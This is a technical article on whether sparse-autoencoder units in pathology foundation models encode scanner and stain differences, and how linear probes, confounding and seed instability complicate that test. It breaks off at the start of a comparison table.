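# Testing interpretable units for scanner and stain information with linear probes

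## Slides, scanners, stains and the units of a pathology model

Computational pathology uses software to analyze digital images of tissue, for tasks such as detecting cancer, grading it or predicting whether it will return. Most current systems use a large neural network that turns each small piece of an image into a list of numbers. A unit is one number in such a list, or more generally one coordinate of a model's internal representation. Researchers have begun to study what individual units represent, and some units track one kind of cell. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit, number 1736 in its model, whose activation rises with the count of plasma cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies.

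Suppose a hospital uses unit 1736 to compare plasma cells in two groups of patients whose slides went through different scanners. If the unit also responds to the scanner, part of the difference between the groups comes from the scanner, and no one can tell how much from the activations alone. A common check is to train a simple classifier to predict the scanner from the units. Researchers take a score no better than chance as evidence that the units hold no information about the scanner. The same check works for stains.

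Scanner and stain are nuisance variables, which means they change the image without changing the biology of interest. The classifier learns from acquisition labels rather than from the nuisance variables themselves. An acquisition label is a record of how a laboratory produced the image, such as the scanner model, the stain or the laboratory's name.

### From tissue to digital image

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the usual preparation in *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning*. A technician fixes the specimen, normally in 10% formalin, draws out the water with increasingly strong alcohol, clears the alcohol with xylene and soaks the tissue in hot paraffin, which hardens into a block. A microtome (a precision slicer) cuts the block into sections a few micrometres thick. These are nearly transparent, so the laboratory stains them, most often with haematoxylin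 and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the surrounding cytoplasm pink. The laboratory then adds a cover slip, and the slide is ready for the scanner.

The thickness of a tissue section affects both the colour and the sharpness of its image. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, cut 16 thyroid specimens at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm, stained all the slides in one batch and scanned them on one machine, so that little apart from thickness varied. The thicker sections were darker and blurrier, probably because thick tissue interferes with the scanner's focusing. Measured nuclei grew with thickness up to about 4 µm, most likely because a thicker slice more often catches a nucleus at its widest. Routine laboratories cut sections anywhere from 2 to 5 µm thick, so a difference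 in cutting practice can be mistaken for a difference in nuclear size.

Staining acts mainly on colour and contrast. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* describes a test film that absorbs stain much as liver tissue does. Its uptake rose almost linearly with staining time (correlation 0.99), and it revealed variation both between staining machines and within them. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* points out that stain solutions also degrade with storage and temperature, and that pathologists prefer different balances of the two dyes. According to Xu and colleagues, laboratories rarely document the dye batch, concentration or temperature.

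The scanner then adds its own changes. Its optics affect sharpness, its light source affects contrast, and the manufacturer's software compresses and processes the image (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025, *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*). *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* explains that a lens with a higher numerical aperture (roughly, one that gathers light from a wider angle) resolves finer texture in the nucleus but keeps a thinner layer of tissue in focus. Pixel size also differs between scanners. It is about 0.50 µm on a Leica Aperio AT2 at 20× and 0.23 µm on a Hamamatsu NanoZoomer S360, so a nucleus 8 µm across would span 16 pixels on the first and about 35 on the second.

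Colour differences between scanners are easy to demonstrate, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several of them. In one public set of breast cancer slides that Xu and colleagues describe, images from an Aperio scanner were pink overall and those from a Hamamatsu scanner were more purple. Duenweg, Bobholz and colleagues (2023), in *Whole slide imaging (WSI) scanner differences influence optical and computed properties*, digitised 192 prostate slides on three devices and found that mean red, green and blue intensities all differed between them. One device was an older microscope that an operator focused by hand, and its images had shadows and banding, so the differences are probably larger than those between two modern scanners.

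Correcting the colour removes only part of the difference between scanners. In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025) scanned a slide of patches with known colours on each machine and used the result to map every image to a common standard. This changed how well an AI system's prostate cancer grades agreed with those of pathologists. But *Standardizing HER2 immunohistochemistry assessment* applied a similar calibration to two scanners and reports that one still gave visibly better sharpness and contrast.

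There is much less evidence on noise, meaning random pixel variation unrelated to the tissue. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* reports different noise levels across three scanners, but each scanner was at a different institution, so differences in slide preparation may account for some of the variation.

Separating these causes takes a deliberate design. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) notes that rescanning a finished slide isolates the effect of the scanner, but this leaves cutting and staining untested. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) uses a prostate cancer collection in which one step varies at a time. The standard sections are 2.5 µm thick and were stained for 4 minutes in haematoxylin and 80 seconds in eosin. Other sections of the same tissue cores are 1 µm or 10 µm thick, or stayed in the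 two dyes for 40 and 10 minutes respectively. Over 8,000 of the standard tissue spots have aligned scans from two makes of scanner.

### Patches, embeddings and slide-level averages

A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software rescales it to a fixed number of micrometres per pixel and cuts it into small squares, called patches or tiles, which the model receives one by one (*Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, 2025). Le and colleagues used patches of 224 by 224 pixels at 0.25 µm per pixel, so each patch covered a square of tissue 56 µm on a side. Cutting up the image doesn't change its colours. Rescaling can matter more, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some noise and fine detail but preserves an overall pink or purple cast. Witte and colleagues shrank their images from 40× to 5× magnification before embedding them.

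The patches usually go into a pathology foundation model, a large model trained once on a great many tissue images, mostly without diagnostic labels, and then used for many tasks with its weights frozen. *HERO* (2026) presents a recent one, trained on approximately 575,000 slides from three scanner platforms. For each patch p, the model returns an embedding x = FM(p), which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The model that Le and colleagues studied returns 384 numbers per patch. Patches that share the visual features the model has learned to detect get similar embeddings.

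Many clinical questions concern a whole slide, so the patch embeddings have to be combined. The simplest method is the slide-level average, X = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_P) / P, where P is the number of patches. Averaging dilutes whatever occurs in only a few patches, but it doesn't reduce a shift that the scanner adds equally to every patch.

Scanners seem to cause shifts of roughly this sort. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plots embeddings from the foundation model H-Optimus-0 for tissue stained with a fixed protocol, with one panel per scanner. The clouds of points keep a similar shape, which suggests a simple, near-linear offset, but a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings can't confirm it. Carloni and colleagues scanned 323 specimens on six devices and plotted slide-level averages for several foundation models. The points grouped by scanner rather than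 by specimen for every model except UNI, and UNI's predictions still varied between scanners about as much as the other models' did. Newer models have not resolved this, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) still treats sensitivity to scanner and stain as a problem across the field.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single coordinates of an embedding are hard to interpret because they tend to mix several things. One coordinate in the model that Le and colleagues examined rises with cell size and also with a purple background, so biology and stain share a number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites the embedding as a longer list in which most entries are zero, in the hope that each entry then follows one concept. Witte and colleagues use the standard form. With z for the embedding,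 the encoder computes

h = ReLU(W(z − c) + b)

and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from h:

ẑ = Vh + c

In their case, z has 768 numbers and h has 3,840, five times as many. Each entry of h is one SAE unit. W is the encoder's table of weights, with one row per unit, and b holds one constant per unit that makes that unit easier or harder to activate. The encoder subtracts c, a list as long as z, and the decoder adds it back. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. V is the decoder's table of weights, and each column is the pattern one unit adds to the rebuilt embedding ẑ, in proportion to the unit's activation.

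Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this loss small:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the sum of squared differences between the rebuilt embedding and the original. The second adds up the activations, which are never negative here, and multiplies the total by λ, a constant the researcher picks. An activation of 2 adds 2λ to the second term, so training tends to keep a unit active only where it reduces the first term by more than that. Witte and colleagues set λ to 0.00001, and Le and colleagues, who expanded 384 numbers to 3,072, set it to 0.004. The two values are not directly comparable, since the effect of λ depends on how large the embeddings are.

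An SAE's loss contains no term for biology. If a change of scanner shifts the embeddings, a unit that tracks the scanner lowers the reconstruction error just as a unit that tracks plasma cells does. The SAE may well learn both units, or one that mixes them.

The order of encoding and averaging can change an SAE unit's activation. If the unit's inputs to ReLU are 1 and −1 for two patches, encoding each patch first gives activations of 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Averaging the embeddings first gives an input of 0 and therefore an activation of 0. Witte and colleagues encode first and then average.

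### The probe and its score

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen activations to predict a label, here the scanner or the stain. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then sums the products and a constant to get a score for one scanner against the other.

Six test patches, four from scanner A and two from scanner B, are enough to define the usual measures of a probe's success. The probe gives each patch a score, and a higher score means that B is more likely. The A patches score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the B patches score 0.4 and 0.7. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets three of the four A patches and one of the two B patches right.

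Accuracy is the share of all patches that the probe classifies correctly, here 4 of 6, or 0.67. A probe that always predicts "A" also scores 0.67, because scanner A is more common. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracies on each class. It is (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625 for the real probe and (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 for the one that always predicts "A".

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a random B patch scores above a random A patch, with ties counting as half. The two B patches and four A patches form eight pairs. The B patch at 0.7 scores above all four A patches and the one at 0.4 scores above three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. The probe that always answers "A" gives every patch the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

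Chance level is the expected score when activations and labels are unrelated. For two classes, it is 0.5 in balanced accuracy and AUROC, regardless of the mix of scanners. For plain accuracy, it depends on the mix, and the baseline is the score of a probe that always picks the more common class, which is 0.67 in this example.

### The inference from a score at chance

If a researcher trains a probe to predict the scanner model from a set of plasma-cell units and gets an AUROC of 0.51 on held-out slides, the usual conclusion is that the units contain no scanner information. The argument for this conclusion has four premises.

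1. These units stand for the concept, in this case plasma cells.
2. The acquisition label captures the nuisance variable, in this case whatever the scanner does to the image.
3. If the units carried information about the nuisance variable, the probe would find it.
4. The probe's score is at chance.

Therefore, the units do not carry information about the nuisance variable.

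## What makes a unit specific to a concept

The first premise is that the tested units represent plasma cells. Without it, a chance score means little, because a scanner probe would also score an AUROC of about 0.5 on a unit that gave every patch a random number. A unit is concept-specific if its activation follows one named concept and few others. Researchers have tried to show this with cell counts, class labels, pathologists' judgement and gene expression.

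### Correlation with cell counts

Le and colleagues at the company PathAI trained their SAE on embeddings from PLUTO, a pathology foundation model. They compared the units' activations with counts of five cell types, including plasma cells, the match for unit 1736. The correlation for each type's best unit ranged from 0.21 to 0.70.

At a correlation of 0.70, the cell count accounts for 49% of the variance in the unit's activation. At 0.21, it accounts for only about 4%, so calling such a unit specific to its cell type is hard to justify.

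A search through 3,072 units will also find some correlation by chance. If no unit had any relation to a cell type, the best one would still reach a correlation of roughly 0.11 on 1,000 independent patches. Neighbouring patches from one slide resemble each other, so 1,000 real patches amount to fewer independent ones, and chance correlations can be higher. Picking the unit on one set of slides and reporting its correlation on another is safer.

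A unit that correlates strongly with the plasma-cell count can still correlate strongly with the scanner. If plasma cells are equally common on two scanners, the squares of the unit's correlations with the count and with the scanner add up to at most 1. A unit that correlates at 0.70 with the count can therefore correlate at up to 0.71 with the scanner, and a unit that correlates at 0.21 with the count can correlate at up to 0.98 with the scanner.

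A unit may also follow several cell types at once. Le and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a quantity falls mostly into one category and high when it spreads evenly over many. With shares p₁ to p₅ for the five cell types, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅)

A unit tied to a single cell type has an entropy of 0, and one tied equally to all five has an entropy of log 5, or 0.70 in base 10. Le and colleagues report 0.42 for SAE units, against a baseline of 0.65. Since an even split between k types gives log k, 0.42 corresponds to about 2.6 cell types and 0.65 to about 4.5. The SAE units are therefore more specific than the baseline, but not specific to one cell type. The 2025 workshop version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, acknowledges that complete monosemanticity (one unit, one concept) needs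 more work.

### Class labels and pathologists' judgement

Some datasets have no cell counts but do have a label for each image. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues trained an SAE on over 40,000 images of single blood cells. For each unit, they collected the images that activate it and used entropy to measure how varied the cell-type labels of those images were. A unit active only on eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, has a label entropy of 0.

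Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Histoscope*, ranked units by how well each one picks out a diagnostic class of colorectal tissue, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To approximate this score, one can sort the patches from highest to lowest activation, calculate at each patch in the class the share of patches up to and including it that belong to the class, and average those shares. If a class has three patches and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the score is about 0.92. A unit that carries no information about the class scores about the class's share of all patches, for example 0.1 for a class that makes up a tenth of them.

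Hossain and colleagues then ran a blinded study in which two pathologists looked at panels of patches for each unit. The pathologists confirmed all 50 units that the software had labelled monosemantic, but they also judged 32 of the 38 "polysemantic" units to be monosemantic, mostly because these followed a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes. Plasma cells also occur in many diagnoses, so a criterion based on diagnostic classes might well reject unit 1736.

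Selecting units by class label can also pick out units that no specialist recognises. Dasdelen and colleagues compared two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and took the 50 units most characteristic of each. Experts saw subtype-specific features in 32 of the 50 units for one subtype, but in only 10 of the 50 for the other. The remaining units may reflect subtle morphology or how the images were made.

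Pathologists usually judge a unit from the patches that activate it most. If a plasma cell unit responds more strongly to one scanner, those patches may all come from that scanner while still showing plasma cells. A reviewer who doesn't know which scanner produced each patch has no reason to object.

In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) consider top patches often insufficient, because tissue is complex and diagnostically important differences can be subtle. They built an image generator that turns an embedding back into a tissue image. They then raised the activation of one SAE unit step by step, held the other units fixed and showed the resulting images to pathologists. For a lymphocyte unit, the lymphocytes became denser. A shift in colour or sharpness along such a series would suggest that the unit also follows the scanner, but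 the absence of a visible shift would prove little unless the generator reproduces scanner differences faithfully.

Dasdelen and colleagues inspected the top images for selected units in four blood and bone-marrow datasets and found the same concepts in each. But this comparison was qualitative, and a unit's top images can show the same kind of cell in every dataset even when its activations are higher in one of them.

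### Agreement with gene expression

Gene expression gives a reference that doesn't depend on the image. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used 27 tissue sections for which an instrument had recorded the position of individual RNA transcripts on the same section that the laboratory stained. It defined 52 cell identities by their marker genes. Plasma cells, for instance, are defined by expression of MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1. A scanner that turns the image purple cannot change the number of JCHAIN transcripts in a patch, but it may change the cell counts that image-analysis software produces.

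Their method, BioScore, first sorts the SAE units of each foundation model into 3,000 groups with similar decoder columns. It then looks for the group g that best fits each cell identity s, using the quality

Q(g, s) = ρ(g, s) − 3U(g, s)

Here ρ is the correlation between the group's activation and the expression of the marker genes over the patches, and U is a penalty for also following other identities. If B cells tend to lie near plasma cells, even a group specific to plasma cells will correlate with B cells. The expected size of that correlation is ρ(s, s′) × ρ(g, s), where g is the group, s is plasma cells and s′ is B cells. U penalizes only the excess over this expected value, and is the square root of the average squared excess across all the other identities.

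Suppose a group correlates at 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells correlate at 0.5 with B cells. The group should then correlate at 0.3 with B cells. If it correlates at 0.4, the excess is 0.1. With B cells as the only other identity, U is 0.1 and Q is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is half what the score would be without the excess.

Without the penalty, the 52 identities shared 34 to 43 distinct groups, depending on the foundation model, so some groups were the best match for more than one kind of cell. With the penalty, the number of distinct groups rose to between 46 and 51. This is a reason to be careful with units chosen by correlation alone, as they were in the PathAI study.

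Vilars and colleagues also trained a supervised probe on the full embeddings to predict 27 of the identities. Across models, the probe's average correlation with the expression maps ranged from 0.33 to 0.54, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the matched groups. This suggests that much of what a model encodes about a cell type lies outside the group that best matches it.

In the PathAI study, Le and colleagues report that their cell-type units, such as those for plasma cells and lymphocytes, have no counterpart in a model trained on natural images. Vilars and colleagues, however, found that the eight pathology models had no clear advantage over three natural-image models on T cells and B cells, the main kinds of lymphocyte, although they scored higher overall (0.299 to 0.371 against 0.214 to 0.232). Patch size may explain the difference. The patches in BioScore were 120 µm across, about twice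 as wide as Le and colleagues', and Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to dominate an embedding at that scale.

All 52 identities in BioScore are biological, so a group is never penalized for following the scanner as well as plasma cells. Adding a scanner label as another s′ would be a simple extension of the formula.

### The scanner comparison in the PathAI study

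Le and colleagues examined scanner and stain directly by comparing patches from one scanner model, the GT450, with patches from all other scanners, and patches stained with H&E with patches in all other stains. For each comparison they computed Cohen's d, the difference between the mean activations of the two groups divided by their pooled standard deviation. If a unit averages 1.2 on GT450 patches and 1.0 on the rest, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.5, then d is 0.4. They plotted d for the cell-type units across the layers of PLUTO and concluded that the model eventually becomes robust to non-biological factors such as the scanner.

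These are effect sizes. The 2024 paper reports no probe scores for scanner or stain, and converting d to a probe score requires assumptions about how the activations are distributed. The workshop version repeats the claim about scanners. No published study seems to have trained a scanner or stain probe on units chosen by any of the criteria above, which is the check this inference relies on.

The closest available evidence comes from *Aletheia*, an unreviewed personal project, and it is weak. *Aletheia* compares SAE features across staining conditions and finds a median shift of 0.21 in Cohen's d for "biology" features, against 0.78 for "artifact" features. But it sorted features into those groups partly by their correlation with stain, and a feature that correlates little with stain will naturally shift little when the stain changes. A probe result is informative only if the units are chosen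 without using the acquisition label.

Le and colleagues' comparison avoids that circularity, but the tissue on the GT450 was not the same as the tissue on the other scanners, so d mixes the effect of the scanner with differences between the specimens, and the two can cancel. If the GT450 raises a plasma-cell unit by 0.3 on average, but its slides contain fewer plasma cells, which lowers the unit by 0.3, then d is zero even though the unit responds to the scanner. A large d may also reflect only a difference in tissue.

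Pooling the other scanners can also hide an effect. For example, scanner B might raise a unit by 0.4 relative to the GT450 while scanner C lowers it by 0.4. With equal numbers of patches from B and C, their pooled mean would match the GT450's and d would again be zero, even though the unit would separate B from C quite well.

Sparse units add a further difficulty because d over all patches can hide a large difference between scanners. A unit might be active on 2% of patches on each of two scanners, with an activation of 1.0 on the first and 1.5 on the second. This 50% increase would badly distort a comparison of plasma cells between two hospitals, but d over all patches is only about 0.06 because 98% of the activations are zero on both scanners. The difference would be obvious over the active patches alone.

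For the unit at 0.21, 96% of the variance is unrelated to its cell type, so a small d could simply mean that the unit is mostly noise. If so, it would pass a scanner check for that reason alone, and the result would not show how PLUTO represents that kind of cell.

The five cell-type units are a tiny part of the dictionary, which has 3,072 units. Le and colleagues also found 1,451 units (47%) specific to immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies colour the cells that carry a particular protein, and two smaller groups of 247 and 374 units specific to other stains. PLUTO's embeddings therefore clearly contain a lot of information about stain, whatever the five cell-type units do. The same probably holds for other models, since *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it evaluated strongly represent the medical centre a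 slide came from. The PathAI result supports a claim about five units at most, and the authors' wording about the robustness of the whole model goes too far.

### One concept split between scanners

An SAE may learn one plasma-cell unit for scanner A and another for scanner B. Similar splits have been seen in language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe earlier work in which a larger SAE replaced one general unit with several narrower ones. In another case, a unit for words starting with L did not activate on "lion" because a separate unit for that word activated instead.

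The sparsity term in the SAE's loss can favour splitting a concept into scanner-specific units. Suppose that plasma cells add a pattern of length 1 to the embedding, and that scanner B adds another pattern of length 1 at right angles to the first. Assume also that each decoder column has length 1, which Paulo and Belrose describe as standard. An SAE with one unit for each pattern represents a plasma-cell patch from scanner B with two activations of 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single unit for the combined pattern represents the same patch with one activation of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has units to spare, training may well produce the combined unit.

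Each unit in such a split would look like a good plasma-cell unit. Suppose that half of all patches contain plasma cells and that half come from each of two scanners, A and B. Unit P has an activation of 1 on plasma-cell patches from A and 0 on all others, and unit Q does the same for B. Each unit then correlates at 0.58 with the presence of plasma cells, well above the weakest of Le and colleagues' five matches. The top patches for both units all show plasma cells, so a pathologist would approve both.

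A scanner probe would catch this if the researcher gives it the units separately. It reaches an AUROC of 0.75 with P alone and 0.875 with both P and Q. If the researcher adds P and Q first, the AUROC drops to 0.5, because the sum is 1 for every plasma-cell patch and 0 for every other patch, regardless of the scanner. Researchers do combine units in practice. BioScore pools the activations in each group, and *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) maps each growth pattern of prostate cancer by summing several named units.

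Both scores are correct. In this example, the scanner doesn't affect a hospital's plasma cell count if the hospital uses the sum of P and Q, but feeding P and Q separately into a diagnostic classifier also gives the classifier information about the scanner. The probe's inputs should therefore be exactly the quantities that the later analysis will use. Choosing the unit using only slides from scanner A would lead to the worst outcome, because P would seem to detect plasma cells perfectly on those slides but would miss all of them on slides from scanner B.

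### Dictionaries that change with the training seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a number called the seed fixes which ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same language model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other so that the paired weights were as similar as possible overall. They counted a unit as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of weights that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

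By this standard, two SAEs of about 32,000 units trained on the small language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their units, and SAEs of about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding seeds increased the number of matches only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the units in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched units had clear meanings, so a good explanation does not guarantee that a unit will reappear in another training run.

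It is uncertain how far this applies to pathology, because the type and size of the SAE matter. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs trained with the λ penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, and less overlap for larger dictionaries. Le and colleagues used the λ penalty and a small dictionary, both of which favour stability. They also matched a plasma-cell unit across two dictionaries, with a correlation of 0.96. By contrast, the SAE released in mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE* has 49,152 units, uses a TopK rule that keeps 250 of them per patch, and comes from a single seed.

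Other pathology studies report looser forms of stability. In BioScore, rankings of the eleven models from two different seeds agreed well on average (a rank correlation of 0.83), but those rankings average over 52 identities and could stay similar while individual groups change. Dasdelen and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds and found 2,936 ± 114 strongly active units, but the units themselves could differ between seeds even though the totals were similar.

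A near-chance probe score for unit 1736 therefore applies to only one dictionary, because the number 1736 has no meaning in any other. To repeat the test, a researcher can train several SAEs with different seeds, use the same criterion to choose a unit from each on slides from every scanner, and fit a separate probe to each unit. If four dictionaries give an AUROC near 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.75, the fifth may have split plasma cells by scanner. A study that had trained only one of the other four would have missed this.

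## When a scanner or stain label counts as a confound

The inference's second premise is that the acquisition label captures the nuisance variable. This can fail because a scanner probe can use any difference between images labelled "A" and "B", whatever the cause. For example, if site A treats more patients with inflamed tissue, its images contain more plasma cells, and a unit that responds only to plasma cells will help the probe tell the scanners apart.

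In that dataset the scanner is a confound, a nuisance variable that is also associated with the biology or the outcome. Whether a scanner is a confound depends on the dataset. If a laboratory assigned its slides to the same two scanners at random, plasma cells would be about equally common on both, and the scanner would no longer be a confound, though it would still change the images in the same way.

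### Three relations between a unit and a scanner

Let U be a unit's activation on a patch, S the scanner, and C the patch's biological class, here plasma-rich or not. The simplest relation between U and S is the overall association. It is absent if the activations have the same distribution on both scanners:

P(U | S = A) = P(U | S = B), or U ⟂ S for short

The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of". An ordinary scanner probe looks for departures from this statement.

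U and S can also be associated within a class. This association is absent if the distributions match for plasma-rich patches and also match for all other patches:

P(U | S = A, C) = P(U | S = B, C) for each class C, or U ⟂ S | C

Finally, there is the causal effect of rescanning. Suppose a technician scans one glass slide on A and then on B, and the unit's activations on the same piece of tissue are U(A) and U(B). The scanner has no effect if

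U(A) = U(B) for every piece of tissue

apart from the small differences that two scans on a single machine would also show.

These relations can disagree because several causal paths connect the scanner with the unit. The scanner affects the image, and through it the embedding and the unit. The hospital also connects them, because it chose the scanner and its mix of patients determines how many patches are plasma-rich. Its laboratory cuts and stains tissue in its own way, which changes how the slide looks before it is scanned.

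The overall association combines these paths. Holding the class fixed removes the path through the patient mix, as far as the class label describes the relevant biology, but not the path through cutting and staining. Rescanning a finished slide leaves only the direct path.

### A false alarm

Suppose that a unit fires, meaning that its activation is above zero, on 80% of plasma-rich patches and 10% of other patches, and that these rates are the same on both scanners. At site A, 60% of patches are plasma-rich, and at site B 20% are. The unit then fires on these shares of all patches:

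Site A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

Site B: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The best probe predicts A when the unit fires and B when it doesn't. It correctly classifies 52% of patches from A and 76% from B, so its balanced accuracy is 0.64. Among plasma-rich patches, the same rule correctly classifies 80% from A and 20% from B, which gives 0.50. Among the other patches, it correctly classifies 10% from A and 90% from B, which also gives 0.50. So U ⟂ S is false but U ⟂ S | C is true, and the probe's above-chance accuracy comes entirely from the patient mix.

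A better plasma-cell unit would score higher on this test and so appear more confounded by the scanner. The balanced accuracy is 0.5 plus half the product of two differences: the difference between sites in the share of patches that are plasma-rich (0.4) and the difference in the unit's firing rate between plasma-rich and other patches (0.7). A unit that fired on every plasma-rich patch and no others would score 0.70. Using the overall probe to pick "scanner-free" units from a dictionary would therefore tend to exclude the most specific ones.

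### A false pass

Now suppose that half the patches at each site are plasma-rich, but the unit behaves differently on the two scanners. On scanner A, it fires on 80% of plasma-rich patches and 10% of the others, as before. On scanner B, the rates are 60% and 30%. This might happen if scanner B produced blurrier images, making plasma cells harder to distinguish from other round cells.

The unit fires on 45% of patches from each scanner, so the probe's balanced accuracy is 0.50. But when the unit fires, the patch is plasma-rich 89% of the time on scanner A (0.40 / 0.45) and 67% of the time on scanner B (0.30 / 0.45). Probes fitted within each class both reach a balanced accuracy of 0.60, but they use opposite rules. Firing indicates scanner A among plasma-rich patches and scanner B among the rest.

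The problem can go unnoticed even if the two effects don't cancel exactly. If the unit fired on 25% of the other patches on B instead of 30%, the overall probe would still reach only 0.51. The scanner isn't a confound in this dataset because the biology is the same at both sites, so a search for confounding alone would miss a change that matters to anyone comparing plasma cells between the two hospitals.

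### What a scanner label stands for

Many studies use the hospital as the acquisition label because datasets usually record it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. For six cancer types, the average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Common colour normalization methods lowered it only modestly.

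The patients also differed between hospitals, for example in age, ancestry and stage of disease. A network given only such recorded characteristics reached an average AUROC of 0.623, so they explain little of the result. But a slide can show biology that nobody recorded.

To compare biological and technical causes, Howard and colleagues took slides from a single hospital and asked a network to pick out 23 target slides among 69. They made the targets differ from the rest in oestrogen receptor status, which is visible in breast cancer tissue, in an artificial staining artefact, or in both. With the artefact on all 23 targets, the AUROC was 1.00, and converting the images to greyscale lowered it only to 0.934. Howard and colleagues conclude that technical differences are the main reason networks can identify a hospital, because these scores resemble those for real hospitals. The simulation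 shows that a staining artefact is enough to produce such scores, but not that it did produce them in the real hospitals.

Technical differences like these can make a model look more accurate than it is. Howard and colleagues kept all slides from each hospital in the same cross-validation fold, so that no model was tested on a hospital it had trained on. With this split, 20 of the 56 patient and tumour features that had seemed predictable no longer were.

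A TCGA hospital label may contain very little information about the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes TCGA's digitisation as centralised. If so, differences between hospitals would come mostly from their patients and how they prepared the tissue. The paper also notes that each TCGA source code stands for one hospital and one cancer type, so a probe that predicts the raw code can do well by recognising the organ.

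*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* reduces this problem by choosing five cancer types and five centres that overlap, with 100 patches for each of 20 combinations of centre and cancer. A classifier given only the cancer type could predict the right centre for at most 25% of patches, no better than always predicting one of the largest centres. Logistic regression on embeddings from the foundation model Phikon-v2 reached 99.3%. The organ can't explain that accuracy, but "centre" still covers the staining procedure, the staining fluids, the imaging equipment and any differences between patients with the same cancer.

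Labels that do name a scanner can have the same weakness. *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* describes a collection in which 50 human breast cancers from Utrecht were scanned with a Leica scanner and 44 canine lung cancers from Vienna with a 3DHistech scanner. A probe that separates these two groups could be detecting the scanner, the laboratory, the organ or the species. The collection also has two more groups of 50 breast cancers from Utrecht, each scanned with a different Hamamatsu scanner. Comparing the three Utrecht groups holds the hospital, organ and species fixed, but each image comes from a different case, so the tissue still varies.

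### What a stain label stands for

A stain label can refer to a difference in colour or to a different laboratory test, and only the first is clearly a confound. Leaving a slide in haematoxylin for ten minutes instead of four makes the nuclei darker but reveals nothing new about them. Immunohistochemistry (IHC) marks a chosen protein, so it gives information that H&E can't. For example, staining for CD138, a protein on the surface of plasma cells, makes those cells stand out in brown. A plasma-cell unit that fires more reliably on such a slide is responding to better evidence about plasma cells, but a probe could still use that difference to separate IHC from H&E.

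The choice of stain also depends on the patient. PathAI's *Introducing PLUTO-4* describes H&E as the routine diagnostic stain, and IHC and other special stains as more specialised. Pathologists generally order the specialised stains to answer a particular question, so those slides come from patients in whom that question arose.

Le and colleagues compared H&E with all other stains. A difference between those groups could reflect colour, the extra information in the other stains, or patient selection. A near-zero difference would also be hard to interpret, because we might expect a good plasma-cell unit to behave differently on a slide that marks plasma cells directly. Comparing protocols for a single stain, such as several H&E recipes, is a better way to test for a confound.

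### Four remedies on the two examples

There are four main ways to separate scanner effects from biology. Matching selects the same number of patches of each class from each scanner before fitting an ordinary probe. A within-class probe uses only images of one class. The partial confounder test shuffles the scanner labels while preserving their relation to the class. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduced this test for prediction models in general. Paired scans are aligned images of the same piece of tissue under two acquisition conditions.

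| Method | False alarm | False pass | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.64 | 0.50 | The biology is equally common on both scanners and no effects cancel |
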